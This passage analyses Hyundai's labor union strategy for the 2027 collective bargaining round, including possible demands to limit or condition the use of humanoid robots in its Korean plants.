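The union will have a chance to ask for more in 2027. Hyundai and the union postponed their dispute over the regular bonus to that year's "collective bargaining". The 2026 round was formally about wages, so the next one should reopen the collective agreement, as in 2025. A clause on robots would belong in that agreement.

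In 2026, Hyundai refused for a long time to discuss the bonus, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers because it considered them outside the scope of wage talks, according to Money Today. That objection would be much weaker in a round about the whole contract, where the union could ask for a rule requiring Hyundai to get the union's agreement before using humanoid robots in a Korean plant, or for a guarantee that no member loses a job or pay because of the robots.

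However, the union will have to balance its demands on robots with those left over from 2026. Money Today warned that the conflict could resume depending on how quickly the National Assembly acts on the retirement age. Members who have waited years for a later retirement may not want to compromise on that demand in exchange for protection against a robot that isn't yet in their plant.

The union has a reason to try anyway, because if the two sides keep to a two-year cycle, they won't renegotiate the collective agreement again until 2029. By then, Hyundai should have at least some months of results from using Atlas in Georgia.
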